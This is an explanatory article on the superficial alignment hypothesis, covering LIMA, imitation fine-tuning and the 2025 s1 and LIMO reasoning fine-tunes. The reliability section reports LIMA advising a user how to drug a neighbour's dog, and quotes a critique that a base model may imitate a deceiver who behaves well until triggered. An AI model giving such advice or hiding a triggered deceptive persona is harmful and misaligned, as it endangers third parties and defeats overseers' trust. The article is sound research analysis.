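# The superficial alignment hypothesis: what fine-tuning on small datasets shows about the abilities a language model already has

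## What does the hypothesis claim, and why would a small dataset support it?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a large language model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and skill in the first and by far the largest stage of training, and that later training mostly teaches it how to present them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the hypothesis under that name in *LIMA* and supplied its best-known support. They took a model that had not been trained as an assistant and trained it further on 1,000 examples. Human judges then rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in 43% of comparisons. Whether this result supports the hypothesis depends on exactly what the hypothesis claims and on an assumption about how much a few examples can teach.

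### The stages of training

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It becomes good at this during pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

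Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA 65B, a model with 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (*LLaMA*, 2023) drew 67% of the model's training data from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and 15% from a second, cleaned-up web collection. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce another question, since the web is full of lists of questions. Base models still contain a lot of factual knowledge. LLaMA 65B correctly answered 68% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, with no further training and no worked examples in the prompt.

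All training after pretraining is called post-training, and most of it is of two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on prompts paired with desired responses, so that the model learns to produce similar responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. GPT-4's training included a version of reinforcement learning in which the scores derive from human preferences. By 2023, developers were using both methods at scale, with fine-tuning datasets that reached millions of examples, so the use of only 1,000 examples was surprising.

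### The definition and its corollary

According to Zhou and colleagues, a model's knowledge and abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people. "Alignment" here means post-training that makes a model useful to people, which is narrower than its usual sense in AI safety. A base model can produce forum quarrels, recipes, source code and encyclopedia entries because its training text contained all of them. In their view, alignment selects the subset of these formats in which somebody asks for something and a patient expert replies. LLaMA's training text contained such exchanges, since Stack Exchange made up 2% of the mixture. Zhou and colleagues then took 400 of their 1,000 fine-tuning examples from Stack Exchange, quite possibly including some of the same pages.

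"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" argues, as a corollary of the hypothesis, that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

The precedent they cite for this is slightly awkward. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four sizes of an earlier language model, T5, on between 32 and 2,048 examples of each of twelve tasks. On some tasks, a few hundred examples improved accuracy as much as an enormous increase in size. T5 with 800 million parameters correctly answered 65% of the yes-or-no questions in a benchmark called BoolQ after 32 examples and 82.5% after 512. GPT-3, which is over 200 times larger and had at most 64 examples in its prompt, scored 77.5%. But extra examples didn't help the same T5 answer trivia questions. On TriviaQA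 it scored 12.0% after 32 examples and 10.7% after 2,048, while GPT-3 scored 71.2%.

Kirstain and colleagues explain the contrast with a question about the capital of Micronesia. A model can name Palikir only if its training text contained the fact. If the question offers Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir as options, the model can eliminate the two famous capitals and guess between the others. Their conjecture is that a model can learn answering strategies such as elimination from a small or medium-sized training set, but cannot learn new facts that way unless the training and test questions overlap heavily. The part about facts suits the superficial alignment hypothesis very well. The part about strategies does not, because a strategy is a skill, if a modest one, and on this account a few hundred examples taught it. (Elimination may equally have lain dormant in T5 all along. Nothing in the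 experiment separates the two readings.)

### Three claims in one

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, divide the hypothesis into three claims, which people often run together:

- A model learns its knowledge entirely during pretraining.
- Post-training is largely about style and does not teach new capabilities.
- A small number of examples can saturate performance on a task, meaning that further examples bring no further gain.

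"Entirely" is a stronger claim than Zhou and colleagues' "almost entirely." A single fact that a model demonstrably learned in fine-tuning refutes the stronger claim but is only weak evidence against the weaker one.

The claims are also independent of each other. Suppose a model has learned the director of every film and the birthplace of every director from pretraining. To say where a given film's director was born, it still has to combine the two facts, and post-training might teach it how. In that case, pretraining would supply the knowledge but not the skill. Or suppose someone invents a cipher that replaces each letter according to a fixed table. A few dozen examples are enough to determine the table, so performance saturates almost at once, but the model cannot have already known a cipher that did not exist. Here saturation holds and "style, not skill" fails. The reverse can also happen,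 since a court's citation rules are purely a matter of format, yet a model might need thousands of examples to apply them without mistakes. Fine-tuning a model on last month's news adds knowledge, perhaps without adding any skill.

Raghavendra and colleagues found such a case when they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems and multi-step questions. Errors of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. They take this as a sign that models do not learn their capabilities entirely in pretraining, because models can improve their reasoning in post-training, "or learn to apply it effectively". But a defender of the hypothesis can accept the second possibility, that a model learns over thousands of examples to apply a skill it already had. The slow improvement is evidence against the claim that performance saturates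 after a small number of examples, but much weaker evidence about where the skill came from.

One problem is that nobody had defined "knowledge" and "capabilities" in this context. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, then offer their own formal definition.

### From a few examples to a latent skill

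A latent capability is a skill that a model has in some usable form but does not show under ordinary prompting. Training elicits a capability if it brings out one the model already had, and confers a capability if it adds one the model lacked. *LIMA* is supposed to be a case of eliciting. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between making behaviours the model can already reach more likely and widening the set it can reach. This distinction does not match the one between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviours it would not have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviours it already had.

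The inference from a small dataset to a latent capability runs as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model did not show the skill.
2. After fine-tuning on a small number of examples, it did.
3. A small number of examples cannot carry a complex skill.
4. Therefore the model already had the skill, and fine-tuning elicited it.

Premise 3 is the disputed one. Premises 1 and 2 report measurements, which can go wrong in ways that researchers know how to check. For instance, whether a model "shows" a skill depends on how many attempts it gets. Touvron and colleagues report that LLaMA 65B solved 23.7% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark when one attempt counted, and 79.3% when any of 100 attempts could count (they also made the sampling more random for the second figure). If somebody finds a prompt that gets the base model to perform the skill reliably, the conclusion follows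 without premise 3.

If no such prompt is found, the argument depends on premise 3. Zhou and colleagues reason that the hypothesis predicts success with few examples, and they conclude that the success they observe "strongly supports" it. But a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the prediction would probably have failed if the hypothesis were false. If 1,000 examples could also teach the skill from scratch, success with them is only weak evidence that the base model already had it.

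The difference in scale makes the premise attractive. The *LIMA* training set holds roughly 750,000 tokens, and LLaMA 65B had already been trained on about 1.4 trillion, or about 1.9 million tokens of pretraining for every token of fine-tuning. At the speed that Touvron and colleagues report for their 2,048 processors, pretraining took about 21 days, and one pass through the *LIMA* set would have taken about one second. Zhou and colleagues trained on their examples several times, which narrows the gap but still leaves it very large.

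This argument is strong for knowledge, because nobody can fit the contents of Wikipedia into 750,000 tokens. It is much weaker for skill, because 750,000 tokens is the length of five or six novels, and plenty of textbooks that teach a complex skill are shorter. The relevant comparison is between what the examples contain and what the model was missing, and the size of the pretraining corpus does not settle that. A model might have nine tenths of what a skill requires and get the last tenth from the examples. It would then be a little misleading to say either that the skill was already there or that fine-tuning created it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the difference in terms of information. A model needs few bits where a capability is already present and many where it is absent. If that is right, the number of examples matters only as a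 stand-in for the number of bits.

### Why a cutoff seems necessary

The dataset must be small for the hypothesis to be informative. If we said that a model has every skill that fine-tuning on any amount of data can bring out, LLaMA 65B would have every skill that anyone could train it to have. So would a network with random parameters, since pretraining is also training. "Has the skill" would mean only "could acquire the skill", and the hypothesis would be trivially true of every model.

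People ordinarily distinguish being able to do something from being able to learn it. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper on how to classify capabilities among the properties of things, gives the example of a student who learns to program in C++. She has acquired a capability, which she could lose only through some material change in her brain. The day before her first lesson, she could learn C++, perhaps very quickly, but she could not yet program in it.

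The boundary is harder to place for language models. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying, in their sense, requires no intentions. A model counts as trying to add 23 and 34 if its output changes when the 23 becomes a 24 and stays the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. It has the capability if such attempts reliably succeed under some choice of prompt and settings. The account preserves the everyday distinction between having an ability and succeeding on a given occasion, so a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries does not lose the ability when the light is bad.

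This gives "latent" a fairly clear meaning in at least one kind of case. When a base model responds to a question with another question, it has not attempted an answer, so its failure is poor evidence that it could not give one. Fine-tuning may change only what the model attempts. If a base model attempts a hard mathematics problem and gets it wrong, format alone cannot explain the failure, though a better prompt might still have led it to a correct solution.

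Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, because they see no difference in kind between tuning a model and training a new one from its parameters. Success after fine-tuning is then, strictly, a fact about the new model. They allow that it can also be indirect evidence about the original. If fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, the original model probably had the ability already. They also suggest that the computation required might measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

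One could go further and set an example-count cutoff, under which a skill counts as latent if it appears after fine-tuning on fewer than some fixed number of examples, say 1,000. This rule is easy to apply and stops "latent" from covering everything. But it treats indirect evidence as conclusive, and it counts examples where Harding and Sharadin would count computation. Examples vary greatly in length, even within one dataset. In *LIMA*, the average response from the how-to site wikiHow is 1,811 tokens long, while the average from Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, is 92.

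## What did fine-tuning on 1,000 instruction examples show?

The 1,000 examples behind *LIMA* are a varied lot, and almost half of the text comes from a single website. Zhou and colleagues drew them from these sources (the shares follow from the average lengths they report):

| Source | Examples | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 17% |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 17% |
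| wikiHow articles | 200 | 48% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 10% |
| Stories and poems from Reddit | 150 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions | 50 | 2% |

Zhou and colleagues put a lot of work into choosing the 1,000 examples. They took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and the top answer to each, as long as that answer scored at least 10. A filter then removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit pieces by hand, because the most popular posts there tend to be jokes. The 200 examples they wrote themselves keep to a uniform tone, and many of the responses acknowledge the question before answering it. This habit improved the model's answers in early experiments, and they guess that it helps the model reason in steps. If they are right, style and skill are not entirely separate, since a habit of phrasing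 can affect how good an answer is.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on this set for 15 epochs, or passes through all the examples. Developers often decide when to stop training by watching perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. Here perplexity got worse as training went on, which is normally a sign that a model is memorising its examples, yet ChatGPT gave the model's answers increasingly high grades. (The grades were partly for layout, as ChatGPT's instructions reserved the top mark for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists.) So the researchers looked at the answers to 50 held-out prompts, chose a saved version of the model by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, and called it LIMA. LIMA therefore depended on 50 more prompts and a good deal of human judgement, as well as the 1,000 examples.

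### The comparison with other assistants

The main test compared LIMA with five other models on 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. The other models were GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's DaVinci003, and Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. Each model answered each prompt once. Crowd workers saw the prompt with LIMA's answer and another model's, and said which was better or that neither was significantly better.

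LIMA's answers were as good or better in 58% of comparisons with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003. Like the 43% against GPT-4, these figures count ties in LIMA's favour. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, contains the full split:

| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
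| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The post's author estimates that crowd workers forced to choose would have preferred LIMA to GPT-4 only 29% of the time, and to Bard 45% of the time. This is a fair complaint about presentation, but as one commenter pointed out, GPT-4 was the best model available, and most models of the time would have done badly against it.

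The results' implications for pretraining are less clear. GPT-4, Claude and Bard each had a different base model from LIMA, so LIMA may have lost to them because LLaMA was weaker or because 1,000 examples were too few. Alpaca 65B is a cleaner comparison because it has the same base model as LIMA, and LIMA won twice as often as it lost. But an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's examples, which are much shorter than LIMA's, and the two training sets also differ in size and in how carefully they were prepared. The comparison shows that 1,000 chosen examples can make a better assistant than 52,000 machine-written ones, but it is weak evidence of where the skills came from. Ratings of LLaMA 65B itself under a good prompt would be better evidence, but the study had none.

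The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers on an absolute scale. They judged 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of the 50 prompts resembled something in the training set, such as a request for advice or a letter, so the researchers put together 20 prompts that did not. LIMA gave 9 excellent answers to these, 7 acceptable ones and 4 failures. One prompt asked for a stand-up routine about an electricity company in the style of George Carlin, and LIMA wrote a passable one.

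LIMA probably learned about George Carlin during pretraining rather than from the wikiHow examples. Success on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence for the hypothesis than the win rates, because it involves abilities that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate.

The sample is small, though, and the graders had built the model. The people who wrote the test prompts were also in close contact with those who wrote the training examples, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets share some assumptions as a result.

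### Thirty conversations

Every example in LIMA's original training set is a single prompt with a single response, so the model was not fine-tuned on multi-turn conversations. When the researchers tested it in ten live conversations, its replies were surprisingly coherent and referred back to earlier turns, but in six of the conversations it failed to follow an instruction within three exchanges.

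They then collected 30 conversations, writing ten themselves and adapting 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. They fine-tuned a new copy of LLaMA 65B on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They also compared whole conversations, and judged the new model significantly better in seven and tied in three. If the two models were equally good, all seven untied comparisons would favor the same model only 1 time in 64, so the improvement is probably real.

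Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability to converse comes from pretraining and that a little supervision can bring it out, because 30 examples are very few for such a large improvement and the model could already converse to some extent without them. The second reason is stronger because the ability was observed before any training on dialogue. The first again depends on the assumption that a few examples cannot teach much.

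In one of the published conversations, the researchers asked each model where it would go first in a time machine. The model without dialogue training chose the 1969 Moon landing, and mostly repeated itself when asked to turn its answer into a fictional essay. The model with dialogue training chose ancient Egypt and, given the same request, wrote a story in which it meets the pharaoh's adviser Imhotep. It probably learned little about Egypt from thirty training conversations, but it seems to have learned that a follow-up request asks for something new to be done with the previous answer.

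The improvement has other possible explanations. One is that the weaker model lost some ability during fine-tuning. Both models in the comparison were fine-tuned, and the weaker one went through its examples several times, all of which stop after one response. This may have suppressed a conversational ability LLaMA already had, and the 30 conversations may only have prevented that. The ability would still come from pretraining, but we couldn't use the number 30 to judge how far the base model was from being a good conversationalist.

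The 30 conversations may instead have taught the model something small and new, such as a simple convention about follow-up requests. Each conversation contains several responses, and the model saw each conversation several times, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn one. Running the same ten conversations with the original LLaMA model, using a prompt formatted as a transcript, would have helped to separate these explanations.

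### Six examples of structured writing

Early versions of LIMA also could not reliably produce text with a structure the user specified, such as an article with certain sections. Zhou and colleagues fixed this by adding only six examples with such requirements. One was a product page with the sections "Highlights", "About the Product" and "How to Use".

They then asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named parts. Without the six examples, the model wrote a fluent executive summary for an invented café and ignored the requested headings. With the examples, it wrote all five parts in order, although the training set contained no marketing plans.

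This result supports the view that fine-tuning elicits abilities a model already has. The model's first attempt already reads like a marketing plan, and six examples on other subjects are unlikely to have taught it what one is. The examples changed which part of the request it acted on. However, the evidence is limited, because the researchers tried only "a few questions" and published two before-and-after pairs.

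The result also makes the number 1,000 look rather arbitrary. Someone who tested the model on structured writing before the addition would have concluded that a large, carefully made fine-tuning set had failed to bring out the skill, but the set only lacked half a dozen examples of the right kind.

### What preference ratings measure

All of these results depend on somebody's opinion of an answer. Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks with right and wrong answers, which *MetaAI* describes as surprising. *MetaAI* argues that users care whether a chatbot can pass a medical exam or write working code, and that preferences are a poor proxy for those abilities.

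Commenters disagreed. One thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. Another objected that some of the proposed benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, measure capabilities that alignment training is very unlikely to improve. That is probably true, but it is a reason to run those benchmarks. If fine-tuning doesn't change what a model knows, its score on a knowledge test should barely change, so running one would have directly checked the hypothesis.

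In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two other open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on the LIMA data and tested them on benchmarks. Both models scored better than their base versions but worse than versions fine-tuned on much larger sets of short questions and answers. However, when GPT-4 judged the answers, it preferred those of the LIMA-tuned MPT-30B to those of the higher-scoring version 60.7% of the time. The LIMA-tuned models wrote longer answers with more bullet points. Raghavendra and colleagues found an even wider gap between preference and accuracy on school mathematics problems. GPT-4o preferred a LIMA-tuned model in 84.4% of comparisons, although that model solved only 14.7% of the problems and the model it was compared with solved 46.5%. On multi-step factual questions, though, the judge's preferences did follow accuracy.

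People have similar weaknesses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to rate the overall quality of model outputs and another to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less sure of themselves, and carefully checked a sample of the answers for errors. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply come across as more assertive.

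The *LIMA* study checked its evaluations by measuring how often judges agreed. Crowd workers agreed with each other at a rate of 82%, and GPT-4 agreed with them at a rate of 78%, with a tie on one side counted as half. This check is weaker if judges share a taste for confident, well-organised prose, because they will then agree whether or not the prose is accurate. Adding a language model as a judge may not help, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models favour vague and flattering answers even more than human annotators do.

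LIMA did well on a test that is sensitive to manner, which is the right kind of test for the part of the hypothesis that says 1,000 examples can teach a model the manner of a good assistant. Testing the claim that the model's knowledge and capabilities came from pretraining requires measuring those capabilities before and after fine-tuning.

### How reliable was the model?

Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response. Only 13 of the training examples show the assistant refusing some or all of a request. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user proposed to drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a medicine and added that it had used this on dogs before. It answered like a forum poster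 even though the researchers had filtered first-person answers out of the Stack Exchange data. If fine-tuning selects one of the many formats a base model has learned, 1,000 examples were not enough to make LIMA use that format consistently.

*MetaAI* offers a theoretical reason to expect this. A base model has learned to imitate harmful and deceptive writers as well as others. A deceiver who behaves well until triggered would write the same good answers as an honest assistant, so the examples cannot rule out the deceiver. A commenter replied that the hypothesis was never a claim that tuning would "ensure" good behaviour. The critic answered that its corollary is still a claim that the model will be "sufficiently" tuned, but conceded that nobody had defined the word and that safe responses 80% of the time might count as sufficient.

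The commenter's argument is stronger, since inconsistent behaviour after 1,000 examples doesn't suggest that the abilities came from somewhere other than pretraining. The argument about deceivers is also too broad, because even a million good examples wouldn't rule out a patient enough deceiver.

### Imitating ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month as *LIMA*, is the most thorough demonstration that a model's ratings don't always reflect its abilities. It tested whether a weak open model could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its outputs. The researchers collected a broad set of ChatGPT's conversations and answers, mostly ones that users had shared online, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared these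 models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which.

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data did not.

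The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after the most fine-tuning. When ChatGPT answered the same question a second time, it used a list again 83% of the time. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a bulleted list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

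These models were trained on far more text than LIMA, and on machine-generated answers, so LIMA may not have had the same failures. But their results show that a model can score higher than LIMA did on much the same kind of test without any measurable gain in ability.

Gudibande and colleagues also tried a narrower dataset of 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, modelled on a benchmark called Natural Questions. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on that benchmark before fine-tuning, 15 after training on the broad conversations and 27 after training on the narrow set, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the gain may be new knowledge, and some may come from the format of the answers. The benchmark requires an exact match, so a model that has learned to reply with just a name will match more often than one that has learned to chat, which may also explain the drop to 15.

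Even so, they agree with the central claim of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their experiments support it fairly well for broad factual knowledge, which did not improve after training on tens of thousands of conversations. The experiments are weaker evidence about skills such as coding and problem solving, because the broad dataset was a mixed collection not designed to teach either one, and the models went through it only once.

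## What did the small-data reasoning fine-tunes of 2025 show?

In early 2025 two research teams applied the *LIMA* method to competition mathematics, which tests the superficial alignment hypothesis harder than chat does because a program can check the answers. Both teams relied heavily on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about one time in a thousand, and tone and formatting don't affect the score. The starting models also attempt the problems and get them wrong, which format alone cannot easily explain.

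Both teams trained on reasoning traces, the written working a model produces before its final answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, had drawn attention to very long traces, in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. OpenAI attributed the model's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then reached a similar level with R1, an openly available model also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. It was therefore surprising that about a thousand examples could bring another model anywhere near o1-preview's performance.

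### A thousand traces

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. Each example paired a question, usually in mathematics, with a reasoning trace and an answer generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The questions were chosen to be difficult and varied. Five passes through the examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview.

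The 1,000 examples contain about 4.7 million tokens, roughly six times as much text as the 1,000 examples in *LIMA*.

Muennighoff and colleagues also introduced budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons. Normally the model ends its trace by producing a special marker, then writes its answer. To make it reason for longer, the researchers block the marker and add the word "Wait" to the trace. To make it stop, they insert the marker themselves. In one example, the model would have stopped after counting two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

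Forcing the model to continue four times raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. The benefit levelled off at about six repetitions, and blocking the marker too often made the model loop. A week after the first release, the team released s1.1, which used the same questions with new traces from R1. It scored 56.7% without budget forcing, and adding "Wait" once or twice made no difference.

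Adding the word "Wait" gives the model no mathematical information, so if the model then solves a problem, it could already solve that problem by reasoning for longer. Budget forcing is therefore a fairly clean example of eliciting an existing capability. But the capability is elicited from the fine-tuned model, so the result is little evidence of what Qwen could do before it was trained on the 1,000 traces.

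### LIMO and its revision

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same Qwen model and used fewer examples, with traces from R1 and two other reasoning models. The project's code repository (GAIR-NLP, 2025) lists an original set of 817 examples and a replacement set of 800, released in July 2025. The original scores were 57.1% on the 2024 AIME and 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The revised paper reports 63.3% and 95.6%.

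The table compares these scores with those from *s1*. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, scored by the s1 team | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Starting model, scored by the LIMO team | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
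| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| LIMO, 800 examples | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

LIMO's score on the science questions in GPQA rose by almost 23 points, which may be the most interesting result here for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its 800 training problems were all mathematical, so they cannot have taught the model much chemistry or biology. The model must have already known a good deal of science and become better at using it. The s1 result is less useful for this purpose because its training questions included biology and physics.

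### How precise is a score out of 30?

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If we treat them as a random sample of possible AIME problems, a score *p* on *n* problems has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For s1's score of 50%, this is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 68%. That interval contains the scores of o1-preview, s1 with budget forcing and both versions of LIMO, so this test cannot reliably rank them.

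The evidence that s1 improved on its starting model is stronger. The starting model scored 26.7% and s1 scored 50.0%. If we treat these scores as independent, they differ by 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. But both models took the same 30 problems, so an unusually easy set would have helped both. MATH500 gives a much more precise comparison. s1 gained 8.6 points on it, and a score near 93% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1 point.

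A model's score can also vary between runs of the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on AIME and another small test. Moving a model to different hardware shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar instability even with random sampling switched off. Two runs would match for thousands of tokens, then differ in one token and end with different answers.

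The two teams' AIME scores for the same Qwen model differ by ten points, or about three problems, which may be partly chance. The s1 team took one answer to each problem, choosing the most probable token at every step, whereas the revised *LIMO* paper averages over four randomly sampled answers. But the teams' MATH500 scores also differ by 4.6 points, and chance is a less likely explanation there, so their prompts or scoring software probably differed too. The original LIMO gained 41 AIME points over its own baseline, but would have gained only 30 over the s1 team's.

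### What did independent tests find?

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 under the same conditions as the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from, averaging AIME scores over ten seeds. Fine-tuning raised the score from 12.3% to 19.0% on the 2024 contest, from 7.3% to 21.0% on the 2025 contest, and from 77.1% to 80.8% on MATH500. It therefore still improved scores in independent testing, but the gain on the 2024 contest was much smaller than the one reported for the 32-billion-parameter model.

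The 2025 contest is a useful check because it took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so its problems could not have been in the model's pretraining text. Several models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the 2024 problems but hardly at all on the 2025 ones, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The supervised models' gains carried over better to the 2025 problems.

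The original s1 did not do especially well on the newer problems. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, it scored 26.7% on the 2025 contest without budget forcing, while s1.1 scored 50.0% and the original LIMO 44.6%. The questions in s1 and s1.1 were identical, so the model that wrote the traces seems to have mattered a lot. (The gap is seven problems, and some of it may be luck.)

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave the 32-billion-parameter starting model and two fine-tuned models of the same size, s1.1 and LIMO, eight attempts at each 2024 problem. They sorted the problems into four levels of difficulty. On medium problems, the starting model averaged about 10% and the two fine-tuned models about 90%.

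That jump is less dramatic than it looks, because it partly follows from how Sun and colleagues sorted the problems. They grouped the problems by how well these same models had done, so a problem that the starting model usually failed and the fine-tuned models usually solved was likely to end up in the medium group.

Their next experiment avoids most of this problem. They fine-tuned the starting model themselves on R1 traces from a single branch of mathematics at a time, such as algebra, calculus or geometry. Given more than 500 sufficiently long traces, the model reached about 90% on the medium problems whichever branch they chose. The traces seem to have taught a way of working that applies across subjects, using mathematics the model already knew. If they had mainly taught mathematical content, a model trained on calculus should have done worse on a contest full of geometry and number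 theory.

The fine-tuned models scored only about 25% on hard problems. One of these problems asks for a length in a triangle inscribed in a circle. Sun and colleagues split its solution into four steps. LIMO completed the first three in 100%, 87.5% and 87.5% of attempts, but the fourth in only 25%. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all four right is about 19%. LIMO solved the whole problem in one attempt out of eight, or 12.5%.

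LIMO apparently had a workable approach to this problem but could not carry it out consistently. Sun and colleagues find the same pattern across the contest's problems. The small-data models could solve about as many of them as R1 when given several attempts, but their average accuracy was much lower. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability requires reliable success, so by that standard 800 examples brought out only part of the skill.

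### Was the model already able to reason?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposes a model to so much reasoning that it can already reason, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. They compare this with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Ye and colleagues propose that a few examples can bring out sophisticated reasoning if the model acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining and the examples work as "cognitive templates" that show how to use it. They call this the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, or LIMO hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the number of examples needed depends on those two conditions rather than on the complexity of the task. They also stress that the model needs space to write out a long solution, which is one reason for training on long traces.

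These explanations differ more than they seem to. Muennighoff and colleagues say the starting model could already reason, whereas the LIMO hypothesis strictly requires only that it has the knowledge. A student might know every theorem on the syllabus but never check her work or abandon a failing approach. A teacher who gets her to do both has taught her something, even if the lesson was short. Ye and colleagues describe their result as eliciting reasoning, but their second condition allows that the examples may have taught the model part of the skill.

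The improvement on GPQA and the experiment with separate branches of mathematics both suggest that the starting model already had the knowledge. It is harder to tell whether it could already reason. One way to check is to let it try each question many times. Muennighoff and colleagues took the most common answer from up to 64 attempts, and the model still scored below s1. However, a majority vote can miss an ability. If a model finds the right answer in 10 of 64 attempts but repeats the same mistake in 20, the vote counts the question as wrong.

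A better measure for this purpose is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 beat its starting model on the 2024 AIME by 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 points with ten. The lead grew with more attempts, so fine-tuning did more than make the model consistent on problems it already solved fairly often.

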